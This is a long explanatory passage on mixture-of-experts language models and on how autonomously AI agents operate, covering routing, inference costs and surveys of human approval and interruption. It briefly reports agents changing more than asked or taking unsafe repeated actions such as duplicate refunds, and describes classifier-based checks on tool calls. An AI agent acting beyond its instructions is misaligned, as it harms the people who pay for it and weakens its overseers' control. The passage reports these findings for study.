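Mixtral's design, with eight large experts, now looks dated. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposed splitting each expert into several smaller ones and choosing proportionally more of them. With 16 experts and k = 2, a router can choose from 120 pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts and k = 8, which allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. The total number of expert parameters and the computation per token stay the same. The hope is that each small expert can specialize more narrowly, because the router can select one ability without also selecting a group of unrelated ones.

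The same design includes one or more *shared experts*, which process every token without going through the router. A shared expert can learn things any token may need, such as basic grammar, which many of the other experts would otherwise each have to learn. In DeepSeek-V3, the layer adds the shared expert's output to the weighted sum of the eight chosen experts' outputs.

The number of experts often depends more on hardware than on language. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a South Korean government project, explains that its developers raised the number from 192 to 256 to reach a target total size. They settled on 256 because it is a power of two and a multiple of 128, which makes the work easier to divide among chips, not because they had a list of 256 subjects.

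### What the design saves, and what it doesn't

Fedus and colleagues tested the benefit by comparing their model with T5, a dense model from Google, on the same hardware. Their Switch-Base model had 128 experts in every other layer but used the same amount of computation per token as T5-Base. It reached a set level of quality in 63 to 73 hours, depending on the capacity factor. A larger dense T5, which uses more computation per token, took 131 hours, and T5-Base didn't reach that level within the 100,000 training steps. This comparison is better evidence than one between models from different companies, which usually also differ in training data.

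In the same experiment, Switch-Base was slower than T5-Base, processing between 860 and 1,000 examples per second compared with 1,600. In theory, the two models do the same amount of arithmetic, so most of the difference must come from routing and moving data.

The larger drawback is memory use. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. Jiang and colleagues point out that Mixtral's memory needs depend on its 47 billion total parameters, not the 13 billion active ones. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's parameters alone take up 671 gigabytes. Fetching experts from a disk as needed would be slow, because the choice changes so often. In the middle layer that Jiang and colleagues examined, a token's first-choice expert was the same as the previous token's about 24% to 28% of the time. This is about twice the 12.5% expected by chance, but the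 expert still changed for about three tokens in four.

A model this large has to be spread over many chips, with different experts on each. The software sends a copy of the token's numbers to every chip that holds one of the experts chosen for that token, and collects the results. In DeepSeek-V3, each copy contains 7,168 numbers. If the software sends eight copies at one byte per number and receives eight results at two bytes per number, a token could generate about 170 kilobytes of traffic per layer, or 10 megabytes over the 58 layers.

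DeepSeek's engineers found that, during training, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. They therefore arranged the work so that chips computed on one set of tokens while data for another set was in transit. They also limited each token to experts on four *nodes* (machines with eight chips each), because connections within a machine were about three times as fast as those between machines. Even so, communication took up 20 of each chip's 132 processing units. DeepSeek-V4 dropped the four-node limit after the engineers redesigned how the work is divided.

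*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a different solution, in which the layer compresses a token's numbers before sending them and expands the results when they return. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses this method to halve each copy from 7,168 numbers to 3,584.

All this favours companies that serve many people at once. If a batch contains 1,024 tokens and each goes to 8 of 256 experts, an expert receives only 32 tokens on average, and a chip wastes time loading the expert's parameters for so little work. In a bigger batch, each expert processes more tokens each time its parameters are loaded. DeepSeek's smallest installation for the stage that generates DeepSeek-V3's replies had 320 chips. Of these, 256 each held one ordinary expert from each layer, and the other 64 held the shared expert and extra copies of the busiest experts. DeepSeek updated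 the list of busy experts about every ten minutes.

Someone with a single machine faces a different trade-off, since they need a lot of memory but only modest computing power. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes a model with 816 billion parameters for high-end Apple desktop computers. Because only 42 billion of those parameters are active at a time, this is much more plausible than running a dense model of the same size.

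### What the experts specialise in

The router chooses experts separately for each token, though the word "expert" suggests that it sends each question to a part of the model that specializes in the subject, such as law or medicine. In DeepSeek-V3, the router chooses eight experts in each of 58 layers, which makes 464 choices per token and about 139,000 for a 300-token reply.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialize by subject by counting which experts processed different kinds of text in the first, middle and last layers. The pattern was nearly the same for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy, and differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on grammar than on subject. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did the spaces that indent lines of code.

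That result is widely quoted, but it comes from one model with eight large experts per layer, and later work is more divided. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one camp that thinks experts specialise in broad fields such as biology or programming, and another that thinks they respond to surface features of the text. Its own analysis supports a view between the two, that experts carry out narrow operations, often within one field. In its examples, early layers put together the parts of words, middle layers handle sentence structure, deeper ones retrieve knowledge about a field, and the last ones deal with formatting. Some experts in the middle and later layers do come close to specialising in a whole field. Jiang and colleagues could have missed such experts, because they compared only three layers and each of Mixtral's experts has to handle many different tasks.

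*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) suggests that the expert may be the wrong unit to study. It examines individual neurons within experts and finds that one expert typically serves several fields, using partly different neurons for each. Differences in vocabulary between fields could explain this, so the study also compared only tokens that appeared in all 18 of its groups of texts. Experts still used different neurons for the same tokens in different fields, so the surrounding text matters too. However, this comparison rests on only 6 to 11 distinct tokens, which made up 9% to 16% of the text.

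If this is right, the studies conflict less than they seem to. An expert can process equal amounts of philosophy and biology, as in Mixtral, but use different neurons for each. I also expect balancing to spread each subject across experts, because a penalty on uneven use within a single text, like the weak one in DeepSeek-V3, discourages sending a whole contract to one expert.

Developers can deliberately build subject experts. *Self-MoE* (2024) describes a model with separate experts for four areas, including knowledge, reasoning and programming. Its router sent programming tasks mainly to the programming expert. Routers that make one choice for a whole text tend to group experts by topic, while those that choose for each token produce finer divisions, according to *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*.

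*DeepSeek-V4* also uses "expert" to mean a complete model trained for one area, such as mathematics, programming or agent work. Its developers trained these models separately, then trained a single model to imitate them all. These experts do specialize in subjects, but they are used to train the finished model, and no router chooses among them when somebody uses it.

### From 1991 to the models of late 2026

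Shazeer and colleagues trace mixtures of experts to 1991 work by Jacobs and colleagues, in which the whole model consisted of several expert networks and a gate that combined their answers. In 2013, Eigen and colleagues used such mixtures as parts of a deeper network. Neither step by itself made large models efficient to run, because if the gate gives every expert some weight, the model has to run them all.

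Shazeer and colleagues made the gate keep only the k highest-scoring experts. Their 2017 language models predated the transformer, and the largest had 137 billion parameters. In one series with roughly equal computation per word, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than one with four experts that were always active. In 2021, the Switch Transformer applied a simpler version to transformers, using one expert per token and up to about a trillion parameters. Mixtral was later released as a strong model of this type that outside developers could run themselves, and DeepSeek's models made it common to use many small experts.

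Most of the large *open-weight* models of 2026, whose parameters anyone can download, use a mixture of experts. The largest covered here is Kimi K3. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 896 experts per layer, of which each token uses 16, plus two shared ones. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* dates the release of its parameters to late July. The figures for Mistral Large 4 come from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Stanciuc (2026) reported the release of its parameters in October, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a smaller model from November.

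| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023, for comparison) | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024, for comparison) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |
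| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

The total number of parameters in these models has grown much faster than the number used per token. Kimi K3 has about 60 times as many parameters as Mixtral but uses only eight times as many per token. Even at four bits per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory.

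Neither the total nor the active parameter count is a good guide to ability on its own. According to its developers, K2-Horizon ranked first or second among open-weight models on most of the agent and programming tests they ran, although it used fewer active parameters than all but one of the models they compared it with. It did less well on expert-level science. DeepSeek's two V4 models suggest that size may matter more for factual knowledge than for reasoning. The smaller model had less factual knowledge, but it came close to the larger one on reasoning when it could generate more text before answering. The larger model has more total and more active parameters, so this comparison can't show how much each contributes.

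## What mixture of experts changes for agents

An expert is only a sub-network inside one layer, with no goal, memory or tools, although the word, like "agent", suggests a worker with a job. If the shop's refund agent runs on DeepSeek-V3, it is still a single agent, even though the routers select 464 experts for every token.

A multi-agent team consists of several agents that exchange messages. The agents can all use the same model, whether it is dense or a mixture of experts.

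*Mixture of agents* is a method for combining the answers of several whole models. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers. Each model after the first layer read all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. Their group of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. With three models in each of three layers, one question requires nine complete answers. These extra answers take more computation, whereas mixture of experts saves computation by skipping most of a network. The "agents" in mixture of agents only write answers and have no tools.

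### What a long run costs

Mixture of experts could plausibly make agents more autonomous. Long runs use many tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, also called *sparse* models, need less computation per token. The saved computation can go toward longer runs, repeated attempts and checks, so an agent can get further before it needs a person.

Long runs use many tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a programming question with a single answer. Most of these were input tokens, because the harness sends the growing history back to the model at every step. Providers charge much less for *cached* input, which their servers have already processed, but it was still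 the largest cost in every phase of the work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose costs the researchers broke down.

Kimi K3's prices show how this happens. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists them, per million tokens, as $3.00 for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15.00 for output. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 300 tokens of model output and 700 tokens of tool results to the context.

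| Type of token | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 30,000 | $0.45 |
| New tool results | 70,000 | $0.21 |
| Cached text | 4.88 million | $1.46 |
| Total | 4.98 million | $2.12 |

A run of 200 steps would cost about $7.25, more than three times as much, because each step rereads a longer history. Cached tokens don't go through the experts again, since the server has stored the keys and values that attention needs. The experts therefore do little to reduce the cost of cached tokens, which is the largest item on the bill.

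The cost of a run is hard to predict. On the same problem, the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. When Bai and colleagues had the models estimate their token use in advance, the estimates were usually too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best). People can also save tokens without changing the model. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that specifying a task carefully can greatly reduce the tokens an agent uses on some programming tasks.

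### How much computation the experts save

For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, so it needs about 74 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size would need about 1.34 trillion, or 18 times as many.

This comparison overstates the advantage of the sparse model, because a developer who wanted a dense model would probably build a smaller one. Google's Gemma 4 family allows a more realistic comparison. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a dense model with 30.7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model called 26B-A4B, whose name indicates about 4 billion active parameters. On those figures, the sparse model needs roughly an eighth as much computation per token. The cost saving may be smaller, because all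 the experts still take up memory and chips have to send data to one another.

A more serious objection is that these figures leave out the work of comparing each new token with the rest of the context. Experts don't make attention any cheaper. If a model has L layers and represents each token with d numbers, standard attention over n tokens brings the total to roughly

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 4 × n × d × L

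With DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and 7,168 numbers per token, the second term would add about 1.75 million operations for every token in the context. DeepSeek-V3's actual attention has different dimensions, so the following figures only illustrate the trend.

| Tokens in context | Sparse model (37 billion active) | Dense model (671 billion) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76 billion operations | 1,344 billion | 18-fold |
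| 10,000 | 92 billion | 1,360 billion | 15-fold |
| 100,000 | 249 billion | 1,517 billion | 6-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1,823 billion | 3,091 billion | 1.7-fold |

Agents have long contexts, so they lose much of the benefit of mixture of experts unless developers make attention more efficient too. The only architectural change in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) was a small component that scores the earlier tokens, so that attention can use only the most relevant ones. *DeepSeek-V4* also compresses the stored keys and values, merging those of every 4 tokens in some layers and every 128 in others. With a million tokens in context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much memory for keys and values. It has more active parameters (49 billion compared with 37 billion), so the saving can't come from using fewer or smaller experts.

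### What cheaper tokens can buy

Extra tokens help only if the agent makes good use of them. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. This suggests that letting a stuck agent continue is a poor way to spend the savings. A bigger budget could still be useful, because some runs may have become expensive only after they went wrong.

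A model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use if it needs a lot of them. Kimi K2 is a sparse model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to company figures Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. It used the most tokens of the eight models and had the lowest accuracy. It used about 2 million more tokens on the problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved, while GPT-5 used under half a million more. These models are now old, and a single case can't show that sparsity caused the waste. But it shows why cost per finished task is a better measure than cost per token.

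Separate attempts are more promising when software can check the results. Suppose an agent fixes a certain kind of bug 60% of the time. If its attempts are independent and the tests always identify a correct fix, three attempts will produce at least one correct fix 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time. In practice, an agent may make the same mistake each time, and tests can miss errors. The shop can try three versions of a bug fix on a copy of its software, but some actions are unsafe to repeat. An agent that tries a £40 refund three times may send £120.

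So cheaper tokens can help agents do more work alone, mainly where software can check the work and undo mistakes, but cheaper tokens don't affect what the shop permits the agent to do.

### When training and generation use different experts

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which can be less stable for mixture-of-experts models. Usually one program generates the model's attempts and another calculates how to change its parameters. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can get slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum.

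These rounding differences usually stay small in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts model they can change which experts the router chooses. If the two candidates for the last available place score 1.0000 and 0.9999, a rounding difference of 0.0002 can reverse their order. Training may then adjust an expert that was not used in the attempt.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, then ran the same text through the training program. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, which is zero when they agree, was 0.0015 for this model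 and 0.00064 for a dense model.

Training methods can partly correct for such differences by weighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain why this works only when the differences are small. If the ratio for token t is 1 + δₜ, the correct weight for a whole answer is the product of the ratios. Common methods work token by token, which amounts to replacing the product with a sum:

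Π(1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σδₜ

For 1,000 tokens with δ = 0.0001 each, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. With δ = 0.001, the product is 2.72 but the approximation is only 2. A change of expert can increase δ, and errors can build up over more tokens in a long agent run.

Ma and colleagues recorded which experts the generating program chose and made the training program use the same ones. This *routing replay* reduced the divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level. They also tested it on an agent that learned to fix software bugs. Without replay, training collapsed after about 90 steps and the agent scored 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified. With replay, training stayed stable and the score was 38.6%. Replay reduced training speed by only 3.45%.

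The drawback of replay is that the router keeps changing during training, so the recorded choices go out of date. Zheng and colleagues point out that replay then trains a slightly different model from the one used after training, which chooses its own experts. *PR2* (2026) adds that experts that the updated router would choose may get no training signal.

Researchers disagree about when replay is worth using. Zheng and colleagues found that it became necessary when they used each batch of answers for several updates. With only one update per batch, correcting the probabilities was enough and gave the most stable training. Ma and colleagues also tried one update per batch, but when they trained one of their two starting models with a similar correction, training collapsed after 105 steps. It did not collapse with replay. The two groups used different training algorithms, which may explain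 their conflicting results.

In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) discarded the 8% of answers for which the two programs used the experts most differently, and let the router choose freely for the rest. They tested this with generation and training running at separate speeds, which makes the answers more out of date. The best scores on two years of the AIME mathematics competition averaged 65.4%, compared with 60.9% for replay and 59.9% for probability correction alone. However, the new method included probability correction and the replay runs did not, so filtering may not explain the whole gain over replay. On a set of logic puzzles, replay scored slightly higher, at 53.9% against 53.0%.

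DeepSeek-V4's developers dealt with the rounding itself by writing low-level software designed to give exactly the same results in training and generation. This removes one source of the mismatch, but answers can still go out of date as the parameters change.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

Rounding also affects models after training. Even if the software always picks the most probable token, the same request can produce different answers. The main cause is the way servers group requests, rather than routing.

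A server processes requests from many people together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that different batch sizes can change how the software divides up long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. In a 2025 article quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the primary reason for variation. This effect of batch size also occurs in dense models.

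The solution is to do the sums in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs. With software that kept the order of the sums fixed, all the outputs matched.

The router adds no randomness, because it makes the same choice whenever it gets the same numbers. But a tiny rounding difference can lead it to choose a different expert, as in training. In models such as the Switch Transformer, tokens skip an expert that is full, so other people's requests can change the output more directly by filling an expert.

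A small variation matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because one changed word in a tool call can return a different result and alter every later step. Preventing such variation may slow the system down. Morph, which sells code-editing models, puts the slowdown at about 34%, though DeepSeek-V4's developers report that their version of one major operation was as fast as the usual one in most cases. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and an agent that miscalculates a refund may make the same mistake every time.

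### Which leading models use the design

OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, use a mixture of experts, as do Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. Google has described Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 as mixture-of-experts models, but later versions may be built differently. The designs of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's closed flagship models are undisclosed. Low prices or fast replies are weak evidence that a model uses a mixture of experts, since a smaller dense model, better chips or a discount could also explain them.

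There is evidence that mixture of experts can make agent runs cheaper, but no direct evidence that it improves agents' decisions. To test whether it does, researchers would need to train a dense model and a sparse one on the same data with the same amount of computation, then run both in the same harness. The Switch Transformer experiments controlled for computation, but they tested how well the models predicted text, not how well they acted. DeepSeek compared its two V4 models on agent tasks, and the smaller one matched the larger on several benchmarks but did worse on the hardest tasks. Both models are sparse, however, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of size than about mixture of experts.

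## What acting without human intervention means, and how often it happens

An agent acts without human intervention while it works without a person deciding, approving or correcting anything. Agents routinely do this for about a minute at a time, and occasionally for an hour or more. Usage data suggest that a person usually starts the work and usually sees the result, so how independent agents seem depends on what counts as intervention.

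### Four meanings of "autonomous"

The shop's owner might call her refund agent autonomous because it can work out the right refund without help, because it is allowed to pay without an employee's approval, because nobody watches it work, or because it starts by itself when a customer's email arrives. Any of these can be true without the others.

An agent can run without supervision even if it can do very little. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with dozens of tools that asks before using each one is more capable but less autonomous. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, also records technical capabilities separately from autonomy and control.

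Organisations can quickly change what they allow agents to do without human approval, even when the agents' abilities haven't changed. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents said they already let some changes reach live systems on automated test results alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Models didn't get worse in that month, though some of the drop may come from differences between the two groups of respondents.

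Permission to act is also a poor guide to whether anybody is watching. An employee can follow every refund on a screen while the agent pays them without asking, or the shop can require approval for each refund from an employee who approves them without reading any. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely.

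*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes "manager" agents that start when somebody reports a bug or at a scheduled time, then assign the work to other agents. A person still wrote the rule that starts them, perhaps months earlier.

### Before, during and after a run

A person intervenes before a run by writing the task, choosing the tools and setting the permissions, and these decisions strongly affect what the agent does later. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). If the owner says at the start to leave the exchange code alone, the agent should follow that instruction at every later step.

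During a run, a person can approve an action, answer a question or interrupt. The harness stops and waits for approvals, and the model stops on its own for questions, so only interruption requires somebody to be watching and to notice a problem.

After a run, a person can accept the result, reject it or ask for changes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions between open-source developers and programming agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a *turn* is the work done between one user message and the next. In another 45.7%, they objected to what the agent had done by correcting it, rejecting the work or reporting a failure. Users therefore pushed back in about half of turns, though counting only interruptions would suggest that the agents needed almost no help.

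Those objections come after a turn but often in the middle of a task, so whether they count as intervention "during" the work depends on the unit of work, a turn or a task. A turn can be fully autonomous in a session that needed 15 corrections.

Reviewing afterwards also offers less protection for some actions than for others. The owner can easily throw away a bad code change, but if she reviews refunds after the agent has paid them, she can only find out what went wrong and try to get the money back.

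### Five levels, defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They set out five levels, based on the role left to the user. The last column applies each level to the shop's discount bug.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The discount bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and leads; the agent helps on request | The owner finds the bug and asks for a suggested line of code |
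| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The owner writes the test while the agent edits the code |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but doesn't take over | The agent makes the fix and asks how to treat old orders |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent asks only for a missing password and for approval to put the fix live |
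| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The agent fixes the bug and puts the fix live |

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. They show how a developer could use the same model, tools and environment to build an agent at any of the five levels. The shop could move its refund agent from level 5 to level 4 by adding one harness rule that holds payments until somebody approves them. On this view, a higher level doesn't mean a better agent, and a very capable agent may belong at level 2 if its user wants to learn the work.

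How much autonomy an agent has also depends on its user. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from testing to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Some developers supervised even testing closely, and others let agents plan on their own.

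The argument is convincing about permission, but it fits less well with the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. If it fails, a person gives gradually more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. This measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its ability. A strong agent built to ask before every payment might pass the unaided round in a test environment and be rated level 5, although it would never act that way for customers. An easier set of tasks would also raise an agent's level without any change to its design.

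They also suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after adding, say, a tool that can alter a database.

### An agent that works all night

Suppose the shop's programming agent works from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. on a copy of the software. In the morning the owner reads its proposed fixes and decides which to release. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), research agents at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, similarly work overnight to improve evaluation scores and have finished code changes ready for review by morning.

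While the owner sleeps, she has even less control than a level 5 observer, who can watch the log and switch the agent off. In the morning she is a level 4 approver, because no code goes live until she agrees. The framework doesn't make clear which of these roles determines the agent's level. Its level 5 example ends with a finished report, which the user presumably reads, so reviewing the work afterwards doesn't seem to lower the level. But level 4 includes approving consequential actions, and putting code live is the consequential action here.

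It makes more sense to assign a level to each kind of action. The agent edits the copy at level 5 and changes the live software at level 4. If the owner let it release fixes at 2 a.m., the same eight hours of unattended work would carry much more risk, even with the same morning review, because customers would have used the new code before she saw it.

Asking a question during the night shift can also cause a long delay. If the agent stops at 11:20 p.m. to ask how to treat old orders, it may do nothing until 7 a.m. The owner could authorize it to decide such things itself, or the harness could let it set the question aside and work on another bug.

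Wu and colleagues tried the five roles in a pilot of their survey, but participants took a long time to interpret the options, so the final version used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. Osmani separates how far one agent goes by itself from how many agents a person coordinates, which a single ladder mixes up. A developer with ten agents that each stop every few minutes is in a different position from a developer with one agent that runs all night. Osmani also assigns levels to tasks, based on how quickly somebody would notice an error, how cleanly they could undo it and what evidence would show that the work is right. By that standard, an overnight run could be reasonable for a well-tested payment system that is easy to restore, and a bad idea for documentation that nobody can check.

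### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use drew on two sources. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers of its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Anthropic analysed each call separately. The other source was Claude Code, where it could follow sessions from start to finish and used samples of about 500,000. The Claude Code data was more complete but covered only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

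Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

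So the typical stretch of unattended work was short and wasn't getting longer, while a few users let the agent run for much longer than before. Duration is a rough proxy for autonomy. A faster model or several sub-agents working in parallel can do the same job in a shorter turn, and an agent that waits ten minutes for tests to finish has a long turn but makes almost no decisions.

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

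Even if only a small share of calls is irreversible, a long run can easily include one. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and they occurred at random, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. But irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many runs would have none and a few would have several.

The 73% figure probably overstates how often people steer agents. Claude did the classifying, and when Anthropic's researchers checked its work, they found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, when an agent screens an ordinary customer's message for abuse, the message can look like a user's instructions. However, staff at an Anthropic customer may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see. The sample also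 overrepresents jobs with many tool calls, which partly explains why software engineering made up nearly half of it.

People were less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step of writing a compiler would take too long. Another is that people who attempt such tasks tend to be experienced users, who supervise less closely.

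Claude also scored calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine monitoring of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records scored lower for autonomy, at 3.2, but higher for risk, at 4.4. Automated cryptocurrency trading was less routine than most of these tasks and scored 7.7 and 2.2, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether anybody executed the trades.

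### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

Experienced Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as newer users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. These habits don't necessarily conflict, since they may not both measure trust.

Suppose an agent proposes 20 actions, one of which is an unwanted edit to the exchange code. An owner who reviews each action makes 20 decisions and refuses the edit, so she has no reason to interrupt. With automatic approval, she makes no decisions until she sees the edit on her screen and stops the agent. She corrects the agent once either way, but the correction counts as an interruption only under automatic approval.

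Anthropic reads the pattern as a change in how people supervise, from checking every action to watching and stepping in. Other explanations fit the same figures. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Claude Code asked for approval by default at that time, so some of the change may come from users eventually changing that setting. And people who stayed for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after 20.

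People seem to interrupt agents mostly to redirect them, and less often to prevent harm. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

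Agents also stop on their own to ask for input. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. Baumann and colleagues, however, concluded that agents rarely stop to ask, although about 69% of their data also came from Claude Code. The two findings are compatible if interruptions and questions are both uncommon. For example, if users interrupted 5% of turns and the agent asked a question in 8%, it would ask more often than they interrupted but still finish most turns without asking.

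Human approval has since become rarer for another reason. By mid-2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started by default in "auto mode", where a second piece of software checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person decides again. Software may therefore have checked an action that no human approved, so the February approval rates are a poor guide to current sessions.

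### Whether models could handle more autonomy than they get

Anthropic claims that AI agents are capable of more autonomy than they use in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It has three pieces of evidence for this, but none is conclusive.

The longest turns grew steadily longer between October and January, without jumps when new models came out. This suggests that ability wasn't the only thing limiting turn length. Anthropic reasons that if ability had been the limit, each release should have produced a jump. But users don't all change their habits on release day, and the product and its user base were changing too, so the smooth rise doesn't establish that models had ability to spare.

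Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Results can therefore improve while people intervene less. But models and tools also improved over those months, which may be why staff needed to intervene less, so the figures don't show that they could have done so in August.

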